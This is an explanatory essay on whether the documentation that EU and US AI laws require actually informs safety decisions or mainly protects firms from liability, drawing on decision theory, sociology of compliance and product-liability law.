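# Mandatory technical documentation for AI: does it inform safety decisions or only protect firms from liability?

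## Which AI documents are mandatory, and what are they for?

Technical documentation is a developer's record of how it designed, trained and tested an AI system, and how it monitors that system. For years developers wrote such records only if they chose to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires them for two large classes of AI. In the United States, a federal rule on hospital software and some state laws on the most advanced models impose related duties. Supporters expect the documents to make AI safer, while sceptics suspect that firms will write them mainly to have something to show a regulator or a judge.

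Suppose a firm develops software that ranks job applicants and compiles a three-hundred-page file on it before selling it. A table on page 212 shows that the rankings are noticeably less accurate for applicants over fifty-five. An employer buys the software, and over two years it passes over several hundred older people who could have done the jobs. When a regulator requests the file and finds the table, the firm can point out that it tested for the problem and recorded the result. That may help the firm's lawyers, but the file protected applicants only if it changed someone's decision, for example by leading an engineer to retrain the model, a manager to delay the sale, or the employer, if it saw the table, to buy something else. An order from the regulator to correct the software would also count, though it would come late for the people already turned down.

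### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Mandatory AI documents have voluntary precursors, including the model card, a short standard document that describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) to make clear what a model is for and to discourage its use where it works badly. They wanted developers to break down test results by group and circumstance, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. One of their examples breaks down a smile detector's results by age and gender.

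A datasheet is the same kind of document for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. Their questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it does not suit. They intended datasheets to make creators reflect on their work and to give users enough information to choose a dataset well.

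A system card is a longer report on safety tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a major model. It has no comparable founding paper, but OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 did much to establish the form among the companies that build the largest models.

Engineers often treat the model card as a head start on legal compliance. *Model cards*, a German guidance page from the aai-institute, notes a large overlap between the usual card and the documentation the AI Act requires, and recommends generating parts of the card automatically from a model's stored data. This saves work and probably avoids copying errors, but it also removes some of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet to encourage. They warned against automating datasheets for that reason.

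### The file for high-risk systems

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as education, employment, credit, policing and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The second covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that has someone else develop a system and sells it under its own name.

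Under *Article 11*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the law, the developer must write the file before the system goes on the market and must keep it current. The file has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. It also has to give national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that certify products) what they need to check this. *Annex IV*, from the European Commission's same online edition, sets the minimum contents in nine points. In plain words, the file must hold:

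1. A general description: purpose, version, the forms in which the firm sells the system, the hardware and other software it works with, the user interface and the instructions for the deployer.
2. An account of how the developer built the system. This is the longest point. It covers the development steps and any ready-made models from other firms; the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs; the architecture and computing power; datasheets on the training data; the human oversight needed; changes planned in advance; test methods, logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"; and cybersecurity.
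3. Capabilities and limits, including accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom the deployer will use the system, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.
4. An explanation of why the chosen performance measures suit this system.
5. A description of the risk management system.
6. The changes the developer has made over the system's life.
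7. The official technical standards the developer applied, or what it did instead.
8. A copy of the declaration in which the developer states that the system conforms to EU law.
9. The plan for monitoring performance after the sale.

The table on page 212 belongs under points 2 and 3 of Annex IV, so a file without it would be incomplete. Point 2 comes closest to recording decisions, since it covers reasons, trade-offs and signatures on test reports. But the annex has no item for rejected designs, the person who approved the release, or what that person had read.

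The pressure to act on a bad result comes from neighbouring articles of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives their current wording. Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 20 requires a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Whether a threshold stops a release depends on how strict the developer makes it, and the Act requires only that it be "appropriate" to the system's purpose.

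The employer in the example has no right to the Annex IV file. Under Article 13 it receives the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight. The instructions need to give performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". The seller can therefore decide to leave the group results, which would have mattered most to this buyer, out of the instructions while keeping them in the regulator's file.

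The developer must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market and hand it over on a reasoned request. The authorities must keep it confidential. An importer must verify that the developer has drawn up the file. Small and medium-sized firms, and since 2026 somewhat larger ones too, may give the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept.

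### The files for general-purpose models

The second class is general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms use to build their own products. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, the law requires documents for these models because firms building on them need to understand them well, both to integrate them and to meet their own legal duties.

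*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to write two technical documents. One is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities, who may see it on request. The other is for firms that build on the model. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two technical documents if they publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) and information on its architecture and use, unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models.

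The regulator's version follows *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Every developer must describe the model's tasks, architecture, size, design choices and the reasons for them, training data, computing power and energy use. Only developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation strategies and results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The version for other firms, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter and covers the model's tasks, use policy, release date, architecture, formats, licence, technical means of integration, and the type and origin of its data. Article 53 requires the documents to give those firms a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", but the Annex XII list includes no test results or known failures.

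The Model Documentation Form, a template in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has the same gap. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, though adherence is not conclusive evidence. Tick boxes in the Form show who each field is for: the AI Office, national authorities, or firms building on the model. All three see the intended uses, but only the AI Office receives the exact number of parameters, while the others get a range. Firms building on the model do not receive the field on measures to detect bias in the training data. They also do not receive the "Decision rationale" field, which covers how and why the developer made its key training choices and has a recommended length of 200 words. The Form has no field for test results; the Code covers evaluations of systemic-risk models in its separate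 chapter on safety and security.

Signatories also commit to supplying, on request, further information that a firm needs for integration or compliance, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secrets. This may turn out to be the most useful provision for anyone choosing a model because it lets them choose the questions, but it only helps those who know what to ask.

| Document | Who may read it | When |
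|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file, high-risk systems | National authorities; a notified body, where one certifies the system | On a reasoned request, for ten years; during certification |
| Instructions for use, high-risk systems | Deployers | With the system |
| Annex XI file, general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities through the AI Office | On request |
| Annex XII information, general-purpose models | Firms building on the model | Without asking; further details on request |
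| Summary of training content | Anyone | On publication |

### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", says this was because the technical standards and the national bodies that were to supervise and certify were late. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

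Article 11 now applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore never need technical documentation if its design stays much the same.

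Developers of general-purpose models already have documentation duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025, though models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The delay did not satisfy critics of the law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic.

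### Five readers and two views

Five kinds of reader could act on these documents. An engineer could retrain the model or add a safeguard. A manager could delay the release. A deployer could buy another product or avoid using this one for certain tasks. A regulator could order a correction or a withdrawal, and a court could decide who pays for the harm. The Act gives deployers instructions and gives regulators access to the documentation. It does not require engineers or managers to consult the file before they make a decision, although they decide first and can prevent the most harm. Article 11 does not mention courts. What a judge sees, and what the firm pays as a result, depends on liability and procedural law.

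The hopeful view is that documentation improves safety both when people write it and when they read it. An engineer who has to state a system's accuracy for older applicants must first measure it, and may find that it is poor. Someone who has to give reasons for a design choice may realize they had none. Later, a buyer or an engineer who takes over the system three years on can learn from the file what its writers knew. The law's timing fits this view, since the file must exist before the sale, while changes are still fairly cheap.

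Sceptics argue that these files are written for people checking compliance. Under Article 11, a file must demonstrate compliance, and signatories of the Code promise to keep their records "as evidence of compliance". A compliance team can meet that standard after the engineers have finished, by describing choices that nobody will reopen. The writers also know that a hostile reader may one day go through every line, which gives them a reason to be vague rather than candid. A file could therefore be complete, accurate and up to date without having influenced any decision.

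Both accounts can be true of the same firm. Writing the file may improve the engineers' work but teach the buyer nothing, or it may inform the buyer without improving the engineers' work. Annex IV files cannot yet show which is more common, because the AI Act doesn't require anyone to have one before December 2027. The available evidence comes from older paperwork, such as medical records and safety files in other industries, from voluntary model cards, and from the few AI documentation rules already in effect.

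## How can one tell whether a document informed a decision?

A document informed a decision if different contents would have led to a different choice. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a person expects to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it. Stanford's tutorial slide *Value-of-Information* gives the key rule: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

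A document informed a decision if different contents could have led to a different decision. Suppose a manager releases a model after reading a clean test report. If a bad report would have led the manager to hold the model back, the clean report informed the release, even though nobody changed course. If the manager would have released the model whatever the report contained, the report did not inform the release, however accurate it was.

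### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm has built a model and must decide whether to release it. One model in ten is defective. Releasing a sound model gains 20, releasing a defective one causes 100 in harm, and withholding either gives 0. Before deciding, the firm can run a test that flags 80% of defective models but also 10% of sound ones.

If ten of a hundred such models are defective, releasing all of them untested yields 90 × 20 − 10 × 100 = 800, or 8 per model. That is better than withholding them, so a firm with no other information would release them.

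If the firm tests all hundred models, the test flags 8 of the defective ones and 9 of the sound ones. Releasing those 17 would gain 9 × 20 = 180 and cause 8 × 100 = 800 of harm, a net loss of 620, so a firm that bears all the harm withholds them. It releases the other 83, of which 2 are defective, and gets 81 × 20 − 2 × 100 = 1,420, or 14.2 for each of the hundred models. Testing therefore raises the result per model from 8 to 14.2, a gain of 6.2 before subtracting the cost of testing.

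Most firms don't pay for all the harm their products do, because some of the people affected never learn the cause and others never sue. Suppose the firm expects to pay only 30 for each defective model it releases, while other people bear the remaining 70. Releasing the 17 flagged models would then gain it 180 and cost it 8 × 30 = 240. The firm still withholds them, but this saves it only 60, so testing is worth 0.6 per model to the firm. If the test costs 2 per model, the firm will skip it, although the test is worth 6.2 per model to the firm and the public together.

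A firm that pays only 10 per defective model gains 180 on the flagged models and loses 80, so it releases them even though nearly half are defective. The test is worth nothing to the firm because it releases every model whatever the test shows.

| Firm's cost per defective release | Result per model, releasing everything | Result per model, withholding flagged models | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
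| 100 | 8 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 17 | 16 | 0 |

The firm starts to ignore the test when each defective release costs it less than 22.5, because releasing the 8 defective models among those flagged then costs less than the 180 it gains from releasing the sound ones.

Suppose a law cuts the firm's cost from 100 to 10 as soon as it has a complete file, whatever the file contains. Before the law, the firm did best by testing and withholding flagged models, which earned it 14.2 per model. With a complete file, it can release everything and earn 17 per model, so it no longer has a reason to learn which models are defective. If the law also requires a test result in the file, the firm will run the test, record the flag and release the model anyway. The firm and the public together then get 8 per model, the same as without a test. If the firm lost its protection by releasing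 a flagged model, it would again face a loss of 620 on the 17 flagged models and would withhold them.

Timing matters just as much, because a document the firm writes after a release cannot have informed the decision to release. It can still lead to a recall, but that is a separate decision, usually more expensive, and it comes too late for some of the people harmed.

The arithmetic leaves out reputation, learning and outside readers. Customers may abandon a firm that knowingly sold a defective model, and for a firm that pays only 10 in damages, the lost business could raise its total cost above 22.5, the point at which it starts to heed the test. A result that came too late for one model may improve the next. A buyer or regulator might gain a lot from a document that the firm itself ignores, but the firm's sums exclude that gain. Outside readers can also hurt the firm. Stanford's slide includes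 the rule that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, but the rule assumes that nobody else can use the information against them. A firm that may have to hand its files to an opponent in court cannot assume this.

*Information Systems in Management Science*, a 1981 article in the journal *Interfaces*, describes the value of information as straightforward to define, but applying the definition to real situations as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". An outsider rarely knows how likely a manager thought each outcome was, or what the manager would have done if the report had been worse.

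### Five tests for a document

Outsiders can, however, look for traces that a useful document would normally leave. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Did the writer finish the document before the choice? Compare the date of the version in use with the date of the release or purchase.
2. Did someone who could stop the choice read it? A distribution list is weak evidence. A question or comment from a person with the authority to delay the release is better.
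3. Could it have come out unfavourably? Look for a pass mark that the firm set in advance, or for bad results in its other documents of the same kind.
4. Did a change follow? The firm may have retrained the model, delayed the sale or narrowed the permitted uses, or a buyer may have chosen another product.
5. Did someone record how they used it? An approval that cites a particular finding counts for more than a signature on a cover sheet.

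The file for the hiring software, with the age table on page 212, does well on two of these. The firm compiled it before the sale, and the table could show a bad result, as it did. The file fails if nobody with authority over the sale read that page, or if somebody read it and nothing changed as a result.

A document almost certainly didn't inform a decision if it came too late to affect it, if nobody with authority read it, or if its conclusion was bound to be favorable. Evidence that documents changed decisions is more persuasive, but looking for it requires many documents. In the invented example, 83 of every 100 models pass the test, and the right response is to release those as planned. Even a firm that acted on every flag would make no changes across ten models in a row about 16% of the time, and across twenty about 2% of the time. An outsider who finds twenty reports and no changes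 therefore has good reason to be suspicious, at least if defects are as common as in the example.

Records that a document was used don't prove that it informed a decision. If a firm retrained a model after a report, an engineer may have planned the retraining before anyone wrote the report. Such records are also easy to fake, because a firm that writes its documentation to protect itself in court can write its meeting minutes for the same purpose. A missing record proves little either, since an engineer may read a result, fix the problem and write nothing down.

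### Signs of defensive documentation

Defensive documentation means records that people write mainly to protect themselves from blame or lawsuits. Because the writer's motive is hard to observe, it is more practical to look for its usual effects on the text. The first sign is that files get longer every year but readers learn no more from them, as happens with medical notes when clinicians paste in earlier entries.

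Documents that don't inform decisions often contain copied text. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and firms adopted new ethics codes. Dobbin's *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* reports that consultants drafted these as one-size-fits-all texts "with no teeth". Such codes can't reflect what went wrong at a particular company.

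Vague warnings are another sign that a document was written to limit liability. "Performance may vary between groups" protects the seller of the hiring software against almost any complaint but gives the employer nothing to act on. A useful warning would state the accuracy for applicants over fifty-five and the tasks for which that accuracy is too low. Late dates are the last sign, especially when many entries were written in the week before an inspection or just after a complaint.

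Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. Standard wording saves time where the facts are the same, and files may grow because systems do. A single sign is therefore weak evidence, but the signs are stronger evidence when a document also fails the five tests.

A document that protects a firm can also inform its decisions. In the invented example, the firm that bears all the harm tests its models and withholds the flagged ones. If a model it released later causes harm, the test report shows that the firm took care. The report protects the firm because the firm used it to decide which models to release. A lawyer's advice may also be the reason anyone tested at all. What matters is whether the protection depends on the firm learning about the risks and acting on them, or only on having the document.

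### Paperwork as ritual

Sociologists have studied why organisations keep paperwork that changes few decisions. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how auditing in Britain and North America grew rapidly from the early 1980s, spreading beyond company accounts to medicine, the environment and teaching, and attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors usually can't judge the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's records of how it controls the work, and organisations learn to produce what auditors can inspect. Power worries that these checks reassure people whether or not the work is any good. Regulators could face the same problem with AI documentation, because confirming that a file covers all nine points of Annex IV is much easier than judging whether the test thresholds were sensible.

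Maltby disputes Power's idea in *There is no such thing as audit society*, while acknowledging its extraordinary success. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics with a model of the audit trail as a formative process, in which keeping records gradually shapes the organisation that keeps them. This model is more a research agenda than a finding, but it allows for records to have real effects inside a firm.

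Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, studied how American employers' paperwork came to count as compliance with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising Edelman's 1992 article, explains that employers therefore had to work out what the term meant and how to measure compliance. They created grievance procedures, training and written policies. In harassment cases, according to Dobbin's review of Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016), employers' lawyers kept presenting grievance procedures as a defence. Judges first mentioned the procedures, then treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence. After that, Dobbin writes, a judge could ignore evidence of widespread harassment and simply check that a procedure existed. Dobbin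 concludes that what sustains such measures is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court".

Edelman's case is strong for American employment law because it draws on many court decisions over time, a survey of employers and interviews with managers. It may apply only partly to the AI Act, which regulators will enforce directly and which lets them demand the underlying test reports. According to *Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies Edelman's ideas to financial regulation, symbolic compliance thrives where the law is ambiguous, clear outcome measures are lacking and legal intermediaries are involved. Some of these conditions seem to hold for the AI Act too, since its "appropriate" test thresholds are likely to stay ambiguous until the missing technical standards appear.

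Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a similar distinction for workplace accidents. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments, while the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so people rely on evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior", though it may also prevent injuries. They think the performance still serves a purpose, because a firm that could not convince outsiders it was doing enough would struggle to stay in business.

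Their paper is a theoretical argument, but fieldwork gives it some support. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social activities. The staff often could not state the objective of a task, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. It therefore matters whether someone who can stop a release reads the document, because a safety specialist may read all of it and still have no say over the launch date.

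### When symbols gain force

The main objection to these accounts is that paperwork adopted as a symbol can later change what a firm does. One reason is that firms hire people to run it, and those people gain a stake in keeping it. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, describe how American employers hired specialists in the 1970s to design equal-opportunity programmes, because enforcement was active and the law's demands were unclear. When the Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s, the specialists defended the programmes as good for efficiency, and the programmes survived. Their survival doesn't show that they had any effect, since staff may defend a useless programme.

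Better evidence comes from *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), which combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the employers' programmes to track the share of white women, black women and black men in management. Increases followed affirmative action plans, diversity committees and dedicated staff, but not diversity training or diversity evaluations of managers, two common programmes. Training and evaluations worked better at employers that had put a person or committee in charge.

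The affirmative action plan is the closest of these to mandatory technical documentation. In 1971 the federal government ordered its contractors to write one, review their workforce each year, and set goals and timetables. It also required them to put a staff member in charge of the plan and give that person authority, resources and access to top management. Many contractors never wrote a plan or let it go out of date, and virtually no employer met its written goals. Even so, an earlier study of 3,091 contractors, which Kalev and colleagues cite, found that the goals had positive effects on hiring.

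These results don't establish causation. Employers that put someone in charge may already have wanted to change, and the federal data put everyone above first-line supervisor into a single category, so they can't show who reached the top jobs. An earlier study of 89 California state agencies found slower progress at agencies with affirmative action programmes, perhaps because those agencies were more integrated to begin with. Still, the pattern across the 708 workplaces suggests that a required document is more likely to change a firm if a particular person has the job of acting on it and the authority to do so.

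## Does documentation protect a firm in court, and does that change what it writes?

American judges came to accept a written grievance procedure as a defence in harassment cases. Most safety documents protect a firm less reliably, because the people suing it can use them too. A report that shows how carefully a firm tested its product may also show that the firm knew about a danger. Lawyers know this, and their advice influences what engineers write down.

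### How a document enters a lawsuit

Suppose a company sells an app that examines a photo of a mole and advises the user whether to see a doctor. Before launch, an engineer reports that the app misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 30% on dark skin. The company launches the app unchanged. It tells a user with dark skin not to worry, and a year later a doctor finds an advanced melanoma.

In the United States the user would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it fell short, and that its failure caused the harm. Companies nearly always owe this duty to people who use their products, so the two sides would mostly argue about what a reasonable company would have done.

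At first the user doesn't know that the report exists. It comes out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents relevant to the case. The company may withhold "privileged" material, mainly confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice and documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. A test report that an engineer wrote to help plan a launch is neither.

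At trial, the company can offer the report as evidence of reasonable care, since it tested the app on different skin types, and the user can offer it as evidence that the company knew about the risk. The report also supports a claim for failure to warn, because a seller must warn people about dangers it knew of or should have known of, and a warning should have included these figures. If the jury concludes that the company knowingly ignored a serious danger, it may add punitive damages to the user's compensation to punish the company.

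Without the test, the user's lawyers would have less to show the jury. But they would still have a case, because the company can also be liable for risks it should have known about, and an expert could testify that testing on dark skin was cheap and obvious. The company would be in the best position if it had acted on the report by retraining the app or telling users with dark skin not to rely on it, because the report would then be its strongest evidence.

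### What a firm gains by following the rules

If a safety regulation had required the company to write that report, American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, would usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A jury could still find the company negligent, because courts treat most regulations as a minimum. Breaking a regulation hurts a firm more than following it helps, because in many states, breaking a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered is enough to prove negligence. A firm therefore has a stronger reason to make its documentation complete than to make it useful.

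A few products get much more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before its sale, after reviewing its design, test data and label, and the manufacturer needed permission for any change that affected safety. The Supreme Court held that this federal approval barred the Riegels' claims under state law, though patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal requirements themselves. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused the same protection to a device that the FDA had only cleared as similar to one already on the market. The Court said that full approval took an average of 1,200 hours of review, compared with 20 hours for clearance. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through clearance, so they do not get this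 protection.

No AI documentation law offers anything close to this. For most uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, the developer assesses its own system, and no outsider has to read the documentation before the system is sold.

Some American states have tried weaker protections. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in effect since January 2026, requires courts to presume that a firm used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise, and the firm needs no document to earn this presumption. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's rules for developers and deployers, and must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A firm that fixes it in time and sends a written statement, with documents showing how, avoids the lawsuit. Otherwise, it faces a penalty of up to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and up to $200,000 for one it could not.

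The Texas Act also has an unusual defence, under which a court may not hold a firm liable if the firm discovered the violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. The defence also covers violations found by internal review if the firm substantially follows the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar framework. This removes one of the main reasons a lawyer would advise against testing. But the defence does not require the firm to fix what it finds, so if courts read it literally, a firm could record a violation, continue it and still be protected. The defence also applies only to cases the attorney general brings under the Act, so it would not protect the company behind the mole app from a negligence claim.

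Colorado had gone further with a 2024 law that would have required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. The law would have presumed that a firm had taken such care if it complied with the law's paperwork and governance duties. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk-management programme and the special defences. Recordkeeping and disclosure duties remain, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). These duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

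Firms may produce the old paperwork anyway. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin predicts that they will turn to governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. Law firms sell this kind of help, but the prediction matches what employers did after the Civil Rights Act.

### The European rules on defective products

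The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

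Where liability does not depend on carelessness, evidence of care is no defence, and proof that the manufacturer knew about the problem matters less than it would in an American negligence case. A safety document therefore matters mostly for what it shows about the product.

*Directive 2024/2853* also gives injured people a way to see the documentation. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. This is a large change for the many European countries that have nothing like American discovery. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes that open the directive, a manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has, and courts should protect legally privileged material.

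Courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose, or if the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks the logging the law requires. In very complex cases, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely, and someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

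This makes a missing Annex IV file a legal risk for an AI developer. The file would be hard to replace in court, and a judge might treat the failure to write it as a breach of a safety rule, though the Directive does not settle whether documentation duties count. A complete file gives no immunity, because compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Warnings also give limited protection. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Skipping a test does not help either, because the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew.

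The Directive still leaves a firm some reason to write less, because a court can order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes an analysis that nobody wrote. The AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring test reports and reasons for design choices. Developers must keep the file for ten years, which is also the normal time limit for claims. But people whose injuries emerge slowly have up to 25 years to claim, and by then the developer may have lawfully thrown the file away.

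The Directive is also limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work, so it doesn't compensate an applicant over fifty-five for being rejected by the hiring software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, but in February 2025 the Commission announced its withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected applicants can still use discrimination law and national rules on evidence, which vary.

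### The price of a written analysis

The best-known examples of documents that hurt the firms that wrote them come from American car makers. In a 1973 memo, the General Motors engineer Edward Ivey valued each death from a fuel fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing these deaths was worth $2.20 per new car (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). Lawyers later showed the memo to juries. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages after a driver burned to death in a GM pickup. In 1999 another awarded $4.8 billion after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The plaintiffs had argued that an $8.59 change to the fuel tank would have prevented the fire.

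Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* also describes a case against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy. The company had considered and rejected a door-latch repair that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Judges later cut or overturned all three awards, but lawyers who advise companies remember the verdicts.

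Ivey's memo was also a poor analysis. The economist Viscusi calculates that, at the $7 million per life then common in the economics literature, the change to the Malibu would have been worth about $77 per car, far more than it cost. The juries may therefore have punished GM for doing the calculation badly or for doing it at all. Viscusi ran two experiments to find out which.

In the first, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car company that had turned down a safer electrical design. The change would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in all, and would have prevented ten deaths. Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. All learned that a court had awarded $800,000 in compensation, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

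| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as courts did | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
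| Analysis, with an explanation that similar work had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's method did worst. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the $3 million figure as an amount to exceed. Yet most participants wanted to punish the company in every version, including the one in which it had done no analysis. Avoiding the analysis made the typical award smaller but did not make an award less likely. When participants read how the company used such analyses, the penalty fell to the level for a company that had done none.

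Participants in these experiments responded individually to a short written story, whereas real jurors hear both sides argue and then deliberate together. The company had also refused the safer design in every version, so the experiments do not show how jurors would treat a firm that found a problem and fixed it. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the first results unsurprising, given the outcry over Ford's decision against an $11 safety change to its Pinto. Judges may react differently from juries, which matters in Europe, where juries rarely decide civil cases. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the lay sample did.

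Viscusi also argues that the verdicts taught car makers to stop analysing safety. The main example is GM's faulty ignition switch, which led to at least 13 deaths and, in 2014, to mass recalls. GM had told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and the 315-page report of the company's investigation mentions no study of the switch's safety. This interpretation is plausible, but companies can say little about safety for many reasons, and a company that fears safety analyses is unlikely to disclose any it has.

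### Lawyers who advise against writing

Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence that legal risk changes what firms write. After a data breach, a firm usually hires investigators to find out how the attackers got in, often through its lawyers so that privilege will cover the findings. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report anyway, and lawyers became less confident that they could keep such reports secret.

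For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and other specialists between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final written report, and about half routinely told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer commissioned reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% of the time after it.

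When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. One lawyer kept recommendations out because, if investigators listed nine and the client adopted three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after the next attack. Some lawyers were willing to order a full report when the breach had harmed nobody or the firm's defences had been good, so firms with more to learn from a breach were less likely to get one.

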